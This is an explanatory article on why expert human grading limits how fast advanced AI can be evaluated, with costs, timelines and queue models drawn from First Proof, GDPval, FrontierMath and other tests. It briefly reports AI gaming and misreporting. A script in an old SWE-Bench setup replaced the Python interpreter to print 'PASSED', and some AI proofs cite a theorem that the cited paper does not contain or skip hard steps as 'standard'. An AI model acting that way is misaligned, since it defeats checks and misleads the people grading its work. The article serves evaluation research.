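# Expert human grading as a limit on how fast advanced AI can be evaluated

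## What is expert grading, and which AI work needs it?

In expert grading, a person with professional or research training in a field judges AI work in that field. AI developers and outside researchers use it when no program can determine whether, for example, a proof is sound or a legal memo is usable. It is one form of AI evaluation, which relies mostly on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method that are used to compare systems. A computer scores traditional benchmarks. When experts do the scoring, results can come no faster than the experts can read, and experts are few, expensive and busy with other work.

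Some coding tasks can be graded automatically, while research proofs need expert readers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 642 programming tasks from real open-source projects. An AI agent reads a description of a bug or missing feature and has fifty minutes to change the code. A program then applies the changes to a clean copy of the project and runs tests that the agent has never seen, which typically takes seconds or minutes. If the tests pass, the agent has solved the task, and nobody has to read its code. Research proofs have no such tests. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten unpublished problems to four AI systems, and two or three specialists had to read each answer because one wrong line can invalidate a twelve-page proof.

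### Graders, labels and baselines

In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast episode from the research institute Epoch AI, Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks there, sorts them by whether an algorithm, a language model or people score the answers.

An automatic verifier is a program that decides without human judgment whether an answer is right. Unit tests, answer keys and proof checkers are all automatic verifiers. Developers use them to train models as well as to test them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes how a verifier scores each of the model's answers, often with just a 0 or a 1, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method works well for mathematics and code. The survey adds that such scores usually capture a narrow notion of quality, and that subjective or context-dependent tasks still need human feedback.

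A model grader is a language model that scores or compares the work of AI systems; many papers call it an "LLM judge". *CL-bench* (2026) uses one in a typical way. Many of its tasks allow several correct solutions, so fixed rules cannot grade them. Domain experts are therefore still needed to write a rubric, a list of criteria, for each task. The model GPT-5.1 then decides whether an answer satisfies the criteria.

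When experts grade directly, each expert's verdict or score on a single piece of work is an expert label. To interpret these labels as a measure of ability, researchers often want a human baseline, which is the result skilled people achieve, or the time they take, on the same task as the AI.

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them or shows the limit of their ability. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher. A high index alone does not prove that AI has mastered a task, because five models with similar low scores would also produce one.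 The coding benchmark above is a clearer case because its best system fails four of 642 tasks.

### The life of an expert-graded test

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) set out to measure whether AI could do the paid work of 44 occupations. Their OpenAI project included nearly every stage an expert-graded test can have.

The team looked for people with at least four years of experience in their occupation, and the average recruit had 14. Each recruit first had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

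The recruits then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished document, spreadsheet or design that a professional produced in response. The deliverable serves as both reference solution and human baseline. The average task takes an expert seven hours, and a few take weeks. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average, with the writers revising between reviews. Mathematics tests also need expert review at this stage. In the First Proof project, a referee checked each human solution for clarity and correctness before the formal test began.

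The next stage, running the AI systems, is the only one that goes at machine speed. The OpenAI team ran each model three times on each of 220 tasks.

Additional experts from the same occupations did the grading. Each grader received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, ranked the deliverables, and wrote down the reasons. One comparison took over an hour on average. Three people graded each sample, so every model needed nine comparisons per task. Removing the labels did not fully hide who had made each deliverable, because Claude models tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

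Graders disagree, and test builders differ in how they handle this. Patwardhan and colleagues pooled the verdicts into a win rate against the human deliverables, without resolving disagreements. First Proof's editors read the referees' reports and issued a single verdict. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says that two judges mark each solution at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. He says the judges settle their assessments through debate and extend the marking rubric as unexpected solutions turn up.

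Finally, OpenAI released the prompts and reference files for the 220 tasks, along with an experimental model grader that its makers do not consider a full substitute for the experts. Such a grader is useful because the recruiting, writing and reviewing are done once, but each new model's work has to be graded, and the experts who graded the last model may have gone back to their jobs.

### Cost, throughput and latency

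People who call expert grading slow may mean that it takes many working hours or a lot of money, that its throughput is low (graders get through few pieces of work in a week), or that its latency is high (each piece of work waits a long time from completion to verdict).

Suppose an AI system has written 100 papers, and an expert needs four hours to judge one. Grading them all takes 400 hours of expert time. Five graders who each work 20 hours a week can judge 25 papers a week and finish in four weeks, while ten can finish in two. Adding graders shortens the queue, which is often most of the wait, but each paper still takes at least four hours to judge, or eight if a second grader has to see the first one's report before starting.

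Some steps cannot be divided among people. Burnham says that mathematicians can simultaneously contribute problems to FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved questions, but that Burnham personally reviews every one. More contributors would lengthen the review queue. Such a step is on the project's critical path, the sequence of dependent steps that determines the shortest time in which the project can be finished.

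AI also adds to the pile. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple model of what happens when output grows and the number of human checkers does not. Let m be the share of checking that machines can do at any scale, V the expert capacity available, κ the capacity that one piece of work uses up, and G the number of pieces. When experts cannot keep up, the share of work that gets checked is

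m + (1 − m) × V / (κG).

If m is 0.2 and there are enough experts to check half of the remainder, 60% of the work gets checked. If output doubles with the same experts, that share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. If m is 1, the share stays at 100% however much output grows. The model does not estimate how much of the unchecked work is wrong. It also holds V fixed, which is reasonable over weeks but less so over years.

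Bad work also takes experts time to grade. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes that the design of First Proof's third round, in October 2026, made the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation.

### The end of the old recipe

For a long time, benchmark builders could avoid most of this. Adamczewski points out that human grading would once have been absurdly expensive, because a benchmark might have a thousand questions. Builders therefore chose tasks that a program could mark. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) lists four features of these tasks: they were text-only, a human expert could do them within several hours, their output was easy to grade, and experts did them better than AI.

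According to the essay, this combination is obsolete. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023. GPQA was expensive for its time, with several experts reviewing each question, and it outlasted many rivals before the best systems saturated it about two years later. The combination stopped working because tasks with all four properties became hard to find. Training probably contributed, since developers can cheaply train AI on tasks that a program can mark cheaply. A test that AI does not already pass must therefore lack at least one of the four properties.

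Benchmark builders can drop each of these restrictions separately. They can add pictures. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears, and top models scored around 40% in May 2026. Builders can also make tasks longer, with a sequence of strategy games or a very large software project. They can set tasks beyond what any human can do, as in FrontierMath: Open Problems, whose questions mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Or they can accept outputs that are hard to grade. For these, Epoch AI recommends using a profession's existing judges. In 2025 the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' papers, and an AI system could likewise try to win a short-story contest or a best-paper award.

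Only this last option requires expert grading. The other three can keep an automatic verifier, though the test takes more time and money to build. So the end of the old recipe does not by itself make AI evaluation depend on expert grading.

Evaluation is moving toward experts because of the kind of question people now want answered. Most paid work does not end in a short answer that is right or wrong. By August 2026, Epoch AI was asking in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* whether AI can go from narrow tasks to messy, open-ended jobs. It pointed to the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare AI deliverables with human work on real freelance projects, and it expected repeated case studies to take over some of the role of benchmarks. It left open whether AI systems do as well on hard-to-verify tasks as on checkable ones, but there is some sign that they do not. In November 2026,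 Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its own capability index, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Burnham accepts that human-graded tests will cost more and produce scores more slowly. A small company's new model can be run on an automatic benchmark the day it is released, but same-day testing will be harder when people have to grade the results. Academic referees are not always available to do the grading, since some fields already have too few to review the work of human authors.

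### No possible program, or no program yet

An expert may be needed to grade an answer because no program can check it, or only because nobody has written that program yet. The two cases look alike to an outsider, but only in the second could a program later replace the expert.

The quality of some work, such as a persuasive slide deck, depends partly on how a competent colleague would receive it. The graders in *GDPval* often weighed structure, style and relevance along with correctness, so they were partly judging this. A model grader can imitate that judgment, but checking how well it does so still requires expert labels.

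The second case includes more work than it seems to, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Factoring a huge number may take years of computing, but a computer can check the factors instantly by multiplying them. FrontierMath: Open Problems relies on this difference. Nobody knows the solutions to its problems, but each contributor supplies a program that would recognize one. Even written proofs belong here in principle, since a computer can check a proof line by line once someone has translated it into a formal language such as Lean. Until then, a mathematician has to read the original.

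Experts who write a verifier do their work before the AI does its task instead of after, and the verifier can then grade every later system without more of their time. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours reviewing and repairing their coding benchmark. They reported results for 11 systems on 642 tasks, or 7,062 verdicts, so the review took less than four minutes per verdict on average.

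Verifiers do not eliminate the labor, because they are often wrong. The repair effort changed or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks. In one, the tests covered only error handling, so a function that always returned "false" could pass. The old setup also ran the tests in the agent's own workspace, where a script that replaced the Python interpreter with a program printing "PASSED" got full marks without changing the source code. Some faults became apparent only when agents were good enough to write reasonable solutions that the tests rejected. Experts therefore have to maintain verifiers, though they can do so on their own schedule.

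Even when only an expert can grade a piece of AI work, it may be used without being graded. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the human capacity to verify as a key constraint on AI agents, but predicts that economic pressure will push firms to deploy unverified work instead of slowing down. A grader who needs three weeks delays a release only if someone is willing to hold it. Whether expert grading limits the pace of AI therefore depends on whether a step that runs at human speed remains after rubrics, model graders, statistics and formal proof have taken over what they can, and on whether anything has to wait for that step.

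## What does it cost to have experts write and grade a hard test?

The two main costs of an expert-graded test are writing the tasks and grading the answers. Grading is easier to estimate. In GDPval, a comparison took over an hour, so nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks add up to about 2,000 hours per model. The cost of writing is harder to estimate because test builders usually publish the number of tasks and experts, but not the experts' hours or pay. The few available figures range from about $200 per question to $7,500 for one mathematics problem.

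### Published costs

GPQA reportedly cost about $100,000, or a little over $220 for each of its 448 questions. Checking the questions added to the expense. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI recalls that, besides the expert reviews, specialists in one science tried questions from another to confirm that outsiders found them hard.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offered prizes instead of wages. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, supplied 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, for a total of $500,000, or $200 per question in the final set. Most contributors received no cash, only the right to be named as co-authors of the paper. The prize total also doesn't show how many hours people worked. If each of the roughly 13,000 questions that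 reached human reviewers took two hours to write, the writers worked 26,000 hours for an average of about $19 an hour.

The organizers also saved reviewers' time by not expecting them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. To catch the errors this missed, they later paid a bounty for error reports, had students from top universities solve a sample of questions in full, and ran two expert audits of 200 questions each.

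FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve, needed scarcer experts (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). To finish Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day retreat, covered their travel, and expected each to bring a problem based on their own research. Each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve earned its author $7,500, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*. At that rate, rewards for the original 50 Tier 4 problems would have totaled $375,000.

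Correcting a test's problems and establishing a human baseline add to its cost. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in June 2026, together 42% of the original 350. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* records a $70,000 grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy in March 2025, partly for a tournament to establish a human baseline.

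Three tests divide the work between people and machines differently. For *Xpertbench* (2026), ByteDance's research group Seed had over 1,000 professionals write tasks from their own work in fields such as finance, law and education. A language model drafted each rubric, an expert rewrote it, and at least one other expert reviewed it. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked freelance engineers for programming tasks in codebases they knew, each with a working solution and a grading program. *OfficeTown*, by Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026), relied least on human writers. Language models played the staff of 23 simulated organizations, and the researchers turned requests that arose in the simulation into 406 tasks. A model also drafted the 4,836 grading criteria, and 71 experts proposed corrections.

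| Test | Size | Experts | Time or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 448 questions | several per question | about $100,000 in total |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues | 2,500 questions | nearly 1,000 contributors | $500,000 in prizes |
| FrontierMath, Epoch AI | 338 problems after corrections | several dozen at the Tier 4 retreat | $7,500 per successful Tier 4 problem |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (review and repair only) | 642 tasks | 23 engineers | 404 hours |
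| *Xpertbench* | 1,346 tasks | over 1,000 | – |
| OfficeTown, Wei and colleagues | 406 tasks | 71 reviewers | – |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues | 100 tasks | 39 authors, 17 of them in the final set | – |

A dash means that the paper's main account of how the test was built gives neither expert hours nor pay. No test in the table has a complete cost breakdown, which would need hours, wages and the number of discarded drafts. When an outside company hires the experts, the client's paper may be vague about wages. *ProfBench* (2025), a test with rubrics written by people with doctorates and business degrees, reports only that a vendor paid them "at or above locally applicable standards". Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI can only guess that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on GDPval.

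### Why each task costs more as AI improves

The writing cost of one usable task is roughly

w × h / s,

where w is the expert's hourly pay, h is the number of hours needed to write and check one draft, and s is the share of drafts that survive. AI progress tends to make all three worse. A task that the best systems fail is one that fewer people can write, so w goes up. It is usually longer, so h goes up. And better systems solve more of the drafts, so s goes down. These effects multiply. If pay rises by half, drafts take twice as long and half as many survive, a usable task costs six times as much.

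Humanity's Last Exam gives the best view of how many draft questions are discarded in making a hard test. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to stump the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1. About 13,000 questions succeeded and went to human reviewers, and 2,500 made the public set. That is about 28 attempts and five reviewed drafts for each public question. The real loss was somewhat smaller, since a contributor could try several versions of one question and the organizers kept some questions for a private set. But current models are much stronger and would answer more of the same drafts correctly, so more would be discarded.

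Vrdoljak and colleagues tried to catch bad tasks early. An author first submitted a short draft and began building the task only after a reviewer approved it. The author then wrote the solution and the grader, and ran the task five times against a frontier model. A senior engineer checked every finished task. Even so, the final 100 tasks came from only 17 of the 39 engineers who had contributed, and none of the other 22 engineers' work appears in the finished test. Most of the recorded rejections were for poor workmanship. In four cases the author had never tested the reference solution, and one task was impossible. The team also selected the final tasks for difficulty against current models. The engineer counts can't be used to calculate s, because they count authors rather than drafts.

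People can also make a draft problem unusable. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes an unsolved problem that was accepted for FrontierMath: Open Problems, then dropped because mathematicians published a solution. Even the least notable problems in that collection must be at least ten years old, and two independent teams must have tried and failed to solve them. Epoch AI retires a problem once an AI system solves it, so the work that went into the problem and its verifier yields only one success.

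Longer tasks also make human baselines more expensive. METR, a research organization, describes AI ability by the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. Suppose a team wants to extend such a test with 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, and wants two people to do every task. The baselines alone require

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours.

At $100 an hour, 3,200 hours of expert time costs $320,000. The total passes $1 million at about $313 an hour, which is plausible for specialists once recruitment, supervision and failed attempts are included. These totals exclude the cost of writing the tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) counts 71 expert attempts at RE-Bench, METR's earlier test of AI research engineering, each limited to eight hours, for a total of at most 568 hours. If AI systems learn to do 32-hour tasks and the next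 test needs 64-hour ones, the same design will take 6,400 hours.

Costs do not have to rise this way for every kind of test. In Adamczewski's MirrorCode, developed with METR, an AI system must rebuild an existing program using its documentation and a copy it can run, without seeing the source code. To make the test harder, Epoch AI can choose a bigger program, whose developers have already done most of the expensive work. The programs so far range from small utilities to about 100,000 lines of code. OfficeTown shows that models can write hard tasks too. The best system tested, GPT-6 Astra, met every required criterion on 74.4% of OfficeTown's tasks. Its failures on the rest are informative only if the criteria are right, so this approach still needs experts to review the tasks, though not to write them.

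### The market in expert labor

AI developers and test builders can hire experts through companies such as micro1, which recruits and vets professionals for AI training and evaluation, and Toptal, a freelance network whose staff wrote the ExpertCrowd-SWE paper. ByteDance recruited through its Xpert Data Platform, using direct registration, referrals and outside vendors. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath recruited academics more directly, by offering prizes, travel money or co-authorship.

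Nobody seems to know how large the pool of qualified experts is. Toptal has more than 30,000 vetted specialists, but they cover many kinds of work, and 39 of them contributed to its benchmark. ByteDance's experts held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licenses. Several dozen mathematicians attended the Tier 4 retreat, and Live Science reported that only a small group of people in the world could have written such questions. None of these figures measures how many others would have taken part for more money.

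The most detailed pay data come from micro1's records for over 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, analyzed in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). On average, they earned about 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50% for the most difficult tasks and the scarcest credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. Someone who normally earns $100 an hour would therefore get about $115 to $125 on average, and $135 to $150 for the most demanding work.

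Some of that gap could come from differences between the experts who do hard tasks and those who do easy ones. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, Esposito and Zhang still found a premium about 28 percentage points higher in the hardest quarter of tasks than in the easiest. The difference remained large when they also accounted for completion time, which suggests clients were paying for judgment as well as effort.

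### The benchmark ceiling

Esposito and Zhang use these data to support a broader claim, that the expert judgment needed for frontier tests is structurally scarce. Their argument starts with a model of what a single test item is worth. Let θ be the item's difficulty, c the ability of the best AI systems, and z the item's exposure, from 0 to 1, through leaks into training data or deliberate optimization by developers. The item's power to tell systems apart is

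φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where φ is a function that peaks when θ equals c, since an item that all systems solve, or all fail, cannot separate them. As c rises, old items lose their value, and builders need new ones with θ close to the new c.

They then assume that the cost of an item, C(θ), is convex, meaning that each additional step in difficulty costs more than the last. Their reason is that a good author needs deep knowledge of a field, judgment that cannot be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. Few people have all of these, and in their view ten thousand ordinary evaluators cannot replace a hundred excellent ones, because the larger group would mostly produce items that are too easy. Since a useful item's difficulty θ must be near the AI's capability c, the cost of replacing worn-out items also rises faster and faster as AI improves.

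Esposito is micro1's chief economist, so the argument that expert labor is scarce and valuable comes partly from a company that sells it, which is a reason to check what the data can support. The model assumes, rather than shows, that cost accelerates as tasks get harder. Difficulty also has no natural unit, so changing the scale can turn a convex cost curve into a straight line. The theory is about how the price of a useful test item changes as AI improves, but the pay data only compare easy and hard tasks on one platform.

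The premiums also look small for a severe shortage. If a 50% premium is enough to bring in professionals for the hardest work, a buyer with a large budget can get much more of it. But the records cover only people who accepted the work, so they omit any surgeon or number theorist who would refuse it even at twice their usual pay.

Training can also reduce some of the scarcity, because familiarity with AI failures and skill in test design are easier to teach than medicine. ByteDance trained its experts to tell an exam question from a real professional task, and had them pass a field-specific exam and a trial assignment before they joined. The argument for scarcity is much stronger for professional knowledge, which takes years to acquire.

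### What laboratories can buy

Large AI companies can afford these tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. A million dollars of human baselines would add 1 or 2% to that. Burnham suggests thinking of benchmark budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. Adamczewski expects the value of knowing what AI can do to grow along with the cost of measuring it.

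Universities and independent evaluators have less money to spend. Even tests with no human graders can strain their budgets, and paying experts would add to the cost. Running nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000. One full run of PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce research papers, costs about $9,500.

Esposito and Zhang add that private builders will spend too little even when a test is worth its cost to society. Suppose a test would cost $2 million to build and be worth a total of $10 million to everyone who relies on it, but its builder could recover only $1 million. A builder that has to cover its own costs would not build the test, although society would gain $8 million after costs. Grants can cover the shortfall, and so can an AI company that wants the test for its own use.

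OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's original problems and owns them, an arrangement that can complicate a test's independence. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI may test any model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with others. Epoch AI arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI to keep some independence. Epoch AI owns the later Open Problems collection and sells access to the verifiers to help pay its mathematicians. When the collection launched in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer.

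Money alone can relieve much of the shortage of experts in large professions such as law, medicine and software engineering. The micro1 premiums suggest that some of these professionals will evaluate AI for moderately more than their usual pay. Money helps less when only a few dozen specialists are qualified for a task. Higher pay may persuade them to give up other work, but it cannot quickly increase their number. If 40 people are qualified and each can spare five hours a week, a test builder gets 200 hours a week. At that rate, 3,200 hours of baselines take 16 weeks, even if the builder has millions of dollars left.

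## Which steps of expert grading take calendar time, and can more experts shorten them?

Reading takes up only a small part of the calendar time of an expert-graded test. First Proof, which tests AI on unpublished research mathematics, is a useful case because its organizers publish their dates, referee numbers and verdicts. They ran three batches of ten problems in 2026. The first had no appointed graders, and the other two had about 30 each.

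### Three batches in one year

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not published. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system for about a week before the team released its answers on 13 February. The team had set no formal grading scheme and assigned nobody to judge the submissions. Mathematicians discussed them on a message board instead. According to Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, but the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. It could also be hard to tell how much a human had helped.

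For the second batch, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 referees, three for each problem. They announced the batch on 14 March and gave teams a month to come forward. Choosing the problems took from March to May. Each contributor supplied a problem with a proof of at most eight pages. In late April the contributors tried their problems on several AI models. These tests led the organizers to drop two candidates whose answers followed quickly from published results.

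The four AI systems ran between 28 May and 1 June, and each had 24 hours for all ten problems. Grading lasted from 4 to 8 June. The referees met at Harvard for the first two days, and the editors then settled the verdicts. The results came out on 10 June, 88 days after the announcement.

The referees worked much as they would for a mathematics journal, without knowing which system had written which solution. There were four possible verdicts:

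- essentially flawless, if any disagreements were about style
- minor revisions, if the solution had a few errors that were easy to correct
- major revisions, if a flaw would take significant work to fix
- reject, if the strategy was not clearly salvageable

Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician from the field repairing the error. If the referee would trust that repair without checking it, the revisions were minor. Major revisions therefore meant that experts would have to read the proof again. A correct, comprehensible proof could not be graded lower than minor revisions for bad writing or missing citations.

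A technical failure left one system without an answer, so there were 39 solutions to grade. The editors judged five essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected 19, almost half of the total. The top two categories counted as passing, and seven problems had at least one passing solution. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on six. It is a harness, meaning software that calls AI models many times and has them check and improve each other's work.

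The third batch followed a similar schedule. The organizers collected problems in August and September, ran five systems from 2 to 5 October, and brought 30 reviewers to Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. They published the results on 14 October. Reviewers now scored correctness, exposition and attribution (credit to earlier work) separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026).

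Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, according to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. A wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero. Suppose that a right proof always earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A system whose proof has probability p of being right can then expect

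p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

points for submitting it. This is positive only if p is above one half, so a system that wants a high score should leave a problem blank when its proof is more likely wrong than right.

A solution counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. By that standard, ProofCouncil solved nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, the academic harness MerLean four and Anthropic's Siege three. Humanize, which runs on a model that anyone can download, solved none. Systems could leave problems blank, but only Siege did so often, on five problems. Blanks and wrong proofs both add nothing to the count of correct solutions, so a team that cares only about that count has no reason to hold back a doubtful proof.

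The separate scores also showed weaknesses that a single verdict could hide. First Proof (2026) reports that a third of ProofCouncil's responses had negative average scores for exposition, although nine of ten were correct. Reviewers found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's.

### The cost of reading

Thirty referees working for two days supply 60 referee-days. In the second batch, that comes to

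60 / 39 ≈ 1.5 referee-days per solution.

This figure is an upper limit on the time spent reading at the meeting, because it counts every hour of both days. It leaves out the editors' work. Since two or three people read each solution, one person's reading and report took at most half to three quarters of a day on average. Because Siege left five blanks in the third batch, there were 45 solutions to read instead of 50, and each took about 1.3 referee-days.

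The machines were much cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's run on all ten problems of the third batch cost $36, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888, about 52 times as much for two more correct solutions. Ten solutions took up about 13 referee-days whichever system wrote them. If experts earned $100 an hour for an eight-hour day, reading them would cost about $10,700. That is roughly 300 times GPT-6 Astra's bill and almost six times ProofCouncil's. (First Proof's actual spending was different, since in the second batch it gave referees modest research funding instead of a wage.)

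The machine costs are also falling. Four months earlier, ProofCouncil's run had cost $3,186, and the run by OpenAI's model at the time had cost $117. The number of referees and the length of their meeting did not change over that period.

### What more referees can shorten

Reading took two of the second batch's 88 days. The first 75 days went by before any AI system had started on the problems.

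| Stage of the second batch | Dates in 2026 | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding problems, systems and referees | 14 March to 28 May | preparing them in advance |
| Running the AI systems | 28 May to 1 June | running all four at once |
| Reading the solutions | 4 to 5 June | more referees, up to a point |
| Deciding the verdicts | by 8 June | little, since the editors need the reports first |
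| Publishing | 10 June | preparing the documents in advance |

Adding referees helps most when there are more solutions to read. If First Proof had tested eight systems instead of four, 60 referees could have read all the solutions in the same two days.

More experts help much less when the aim is to finish sooner. A referee in the second batch had up to four solutions to the same problem, or about half a day for each. With 90 more referees, or 120 in all, each could have read just one solution and finished in half a day, which would have saved a day and a half out of 88 days. The larger group would probably also have spent more hours in total, because four times as many people would have had to understand each problem before judging a solution.

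The extra referees would also need to come from the right fields. Abouzaid and colleagues asked the people who wrote the problems to suggest referees, and it took several rounds of invitations to confirm three per problem. An expert on lattices who finishes early cannot take over a proof about random differential equations. The 30 referees were divided into ten panels of three, and the editors could not finish until the slowest panel had.

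A single proof is also hard to divide among referees. Two people can check different parts, but somebody has to check that the parts fit together, and some errors are in how they fit. In one rejected solution to the fifth problem, the AI system cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except on a negligible set. To catch this, a referee had to know the theorem and see that the argument needed the stronger version. The organizers thought a non-expert would have had trouble locating the error.

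The reading time is hard to predict as well. A false solution to the fourth problem relied on a "quoted theorem" essentially the same as the statement to be proved, and all three referees noticed that the cited paper contains no such theorem. A solution to the eighth problem took more thought because it relied on a claim that is not in the literature but that the referees believed to be true. They spent a lot of time trying to prove it and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. Moskowitz writes that even some correct proofs were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them.

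The AI systems' style made their proofs harder to check. Referees repeatedly found routine steps worked out in meticulous detail and the hardest step skipped, sometimes with a remark that it followed from "standard arguments". The length of such a proof is a poor predictor of how long it will take to check, because the referee may have to reconstruct the missing step.

After a flawed proof is scored, an expert must still rewrite it, and someone must then read the new version, before anyone can use it. One referee estimated that rewriting a solution to the tenth problem would take an expert two days to perhaps a week. First Proof avoided this delay because it only gave each solution a verdict, but a journal or research team that wanted the theorem would have to wait for the repair.

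### What planning can shorten

Most of what took up the 75 days before the first run could be done before a new AI model is ready. A standing panel of experts could agree to keep certain dates free. Organizers could have a stock of problems ready, and they could settle the rules for entering once and reuse them.

Some evidence suggests that mathematicians would supply the problems. A ProofCouncil team member told Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that when the team asked for practice problems before the second batch, it received 30 within days. But those problems did not have to pass First Proof's checks. The paper on the first batch estimates that a typical mathematician might create and answer only a few suitable questions a year. Each question can be used in only one batch, because the organizers publish the problems and solutions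 afterward.

Stockpiled problems also lose value over time. An author may want to publish the proof, another mathematician may find it first, or a new AI model may make the problem easy. The second batch's contributors had to keep their problems away from AI systems, except where the provider retained no data, and to refuse work for AI companies from March to September 2026. Fewer people would accept such conditions for two years than for six months. So stockpiling makes sense for a batch or two ahead, but probably not much further.

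If the problems and referees had been ready, the evaluation would have taken about 13 days from the first run to publication. Running the systems at the same time would shorten that further. Running would take one day, reading two and the verdicts three, so a well-prepared batch could plausibly finish in about a week. Paying for 90 more referees without this preparation would save far less time.

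The preparation for a batch does not help grade a system that misses it. Jiang and colleagues tried their own harness, Ansatz, which was not among the five official entrants, on the third batch's problems. They had a second language model compare its results with the published answers and caution that these grades are not reviews of the proofs. The official referees' reports are public, and researchers have used First Proof reports to test model graders, but a report on one proof is not enough to determine whether a different proof is right. The next batch is due in the first half of January 2027.

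### When a backlog grows

First Proof's organizers know roughly how many solutions will arrive and when. In ordinary research and business, AI work keeps coming. Let a be the number of pieces that arrive each week, h the expert hours that each one needs, and H the expert hours available each week. The backlog grows whenever

a × h > H.

Suppose 30 experts can each spare four hours a week, so H is 120. If each proof needs 12 expert hours, they can finish ten a week. If 15 arrive each week, the backlog grows by five a week and reaches 60 after 12 weeks. If the experts grade proofs in the order they arrive, a proof that arrives then will wait about six weeks before anyone opens it, even though reading it takes at most a few days.

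Adding 15 experts would raise H to 180 and stop the backlog from growing, but new proofs would still have to wait behind the 60 already there. With 60 experts, the group could finish 20 proofs a week and clear the backlog in another 12 weeks. A group with no spare capacity also never recovers from a burst of new work, such as OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in October 2026.

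The other two quantities can change too. Negative marking lowers a if it persuades AI developers to hold back proofs that are probably wrong. Clearer writing lowers h. If it cut the reading time from 12 hours to eight, the original 30 experts could handle all 15 proofs a week, the same gain as adding 15 experts. Eight hours is only a guess, but the referees' complaints suggest that clearer writing would save time. One described a correct solution to the sixth problem as "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. AI developers can improve the writing without recruiting anyone, and the third batch's exposition scores show that it still needs much improvement.

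### Borrowing judges who are already at work

Using a profession's existing judges, as Epoch AI suggests, would also avoid the months of preparation. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges gave a Google DeepMind system 35 of 42 points for solving five of the six problems. OpenAI reported the same score for its own system, but its graders were three former Olympiad medalists it had recruited itself.

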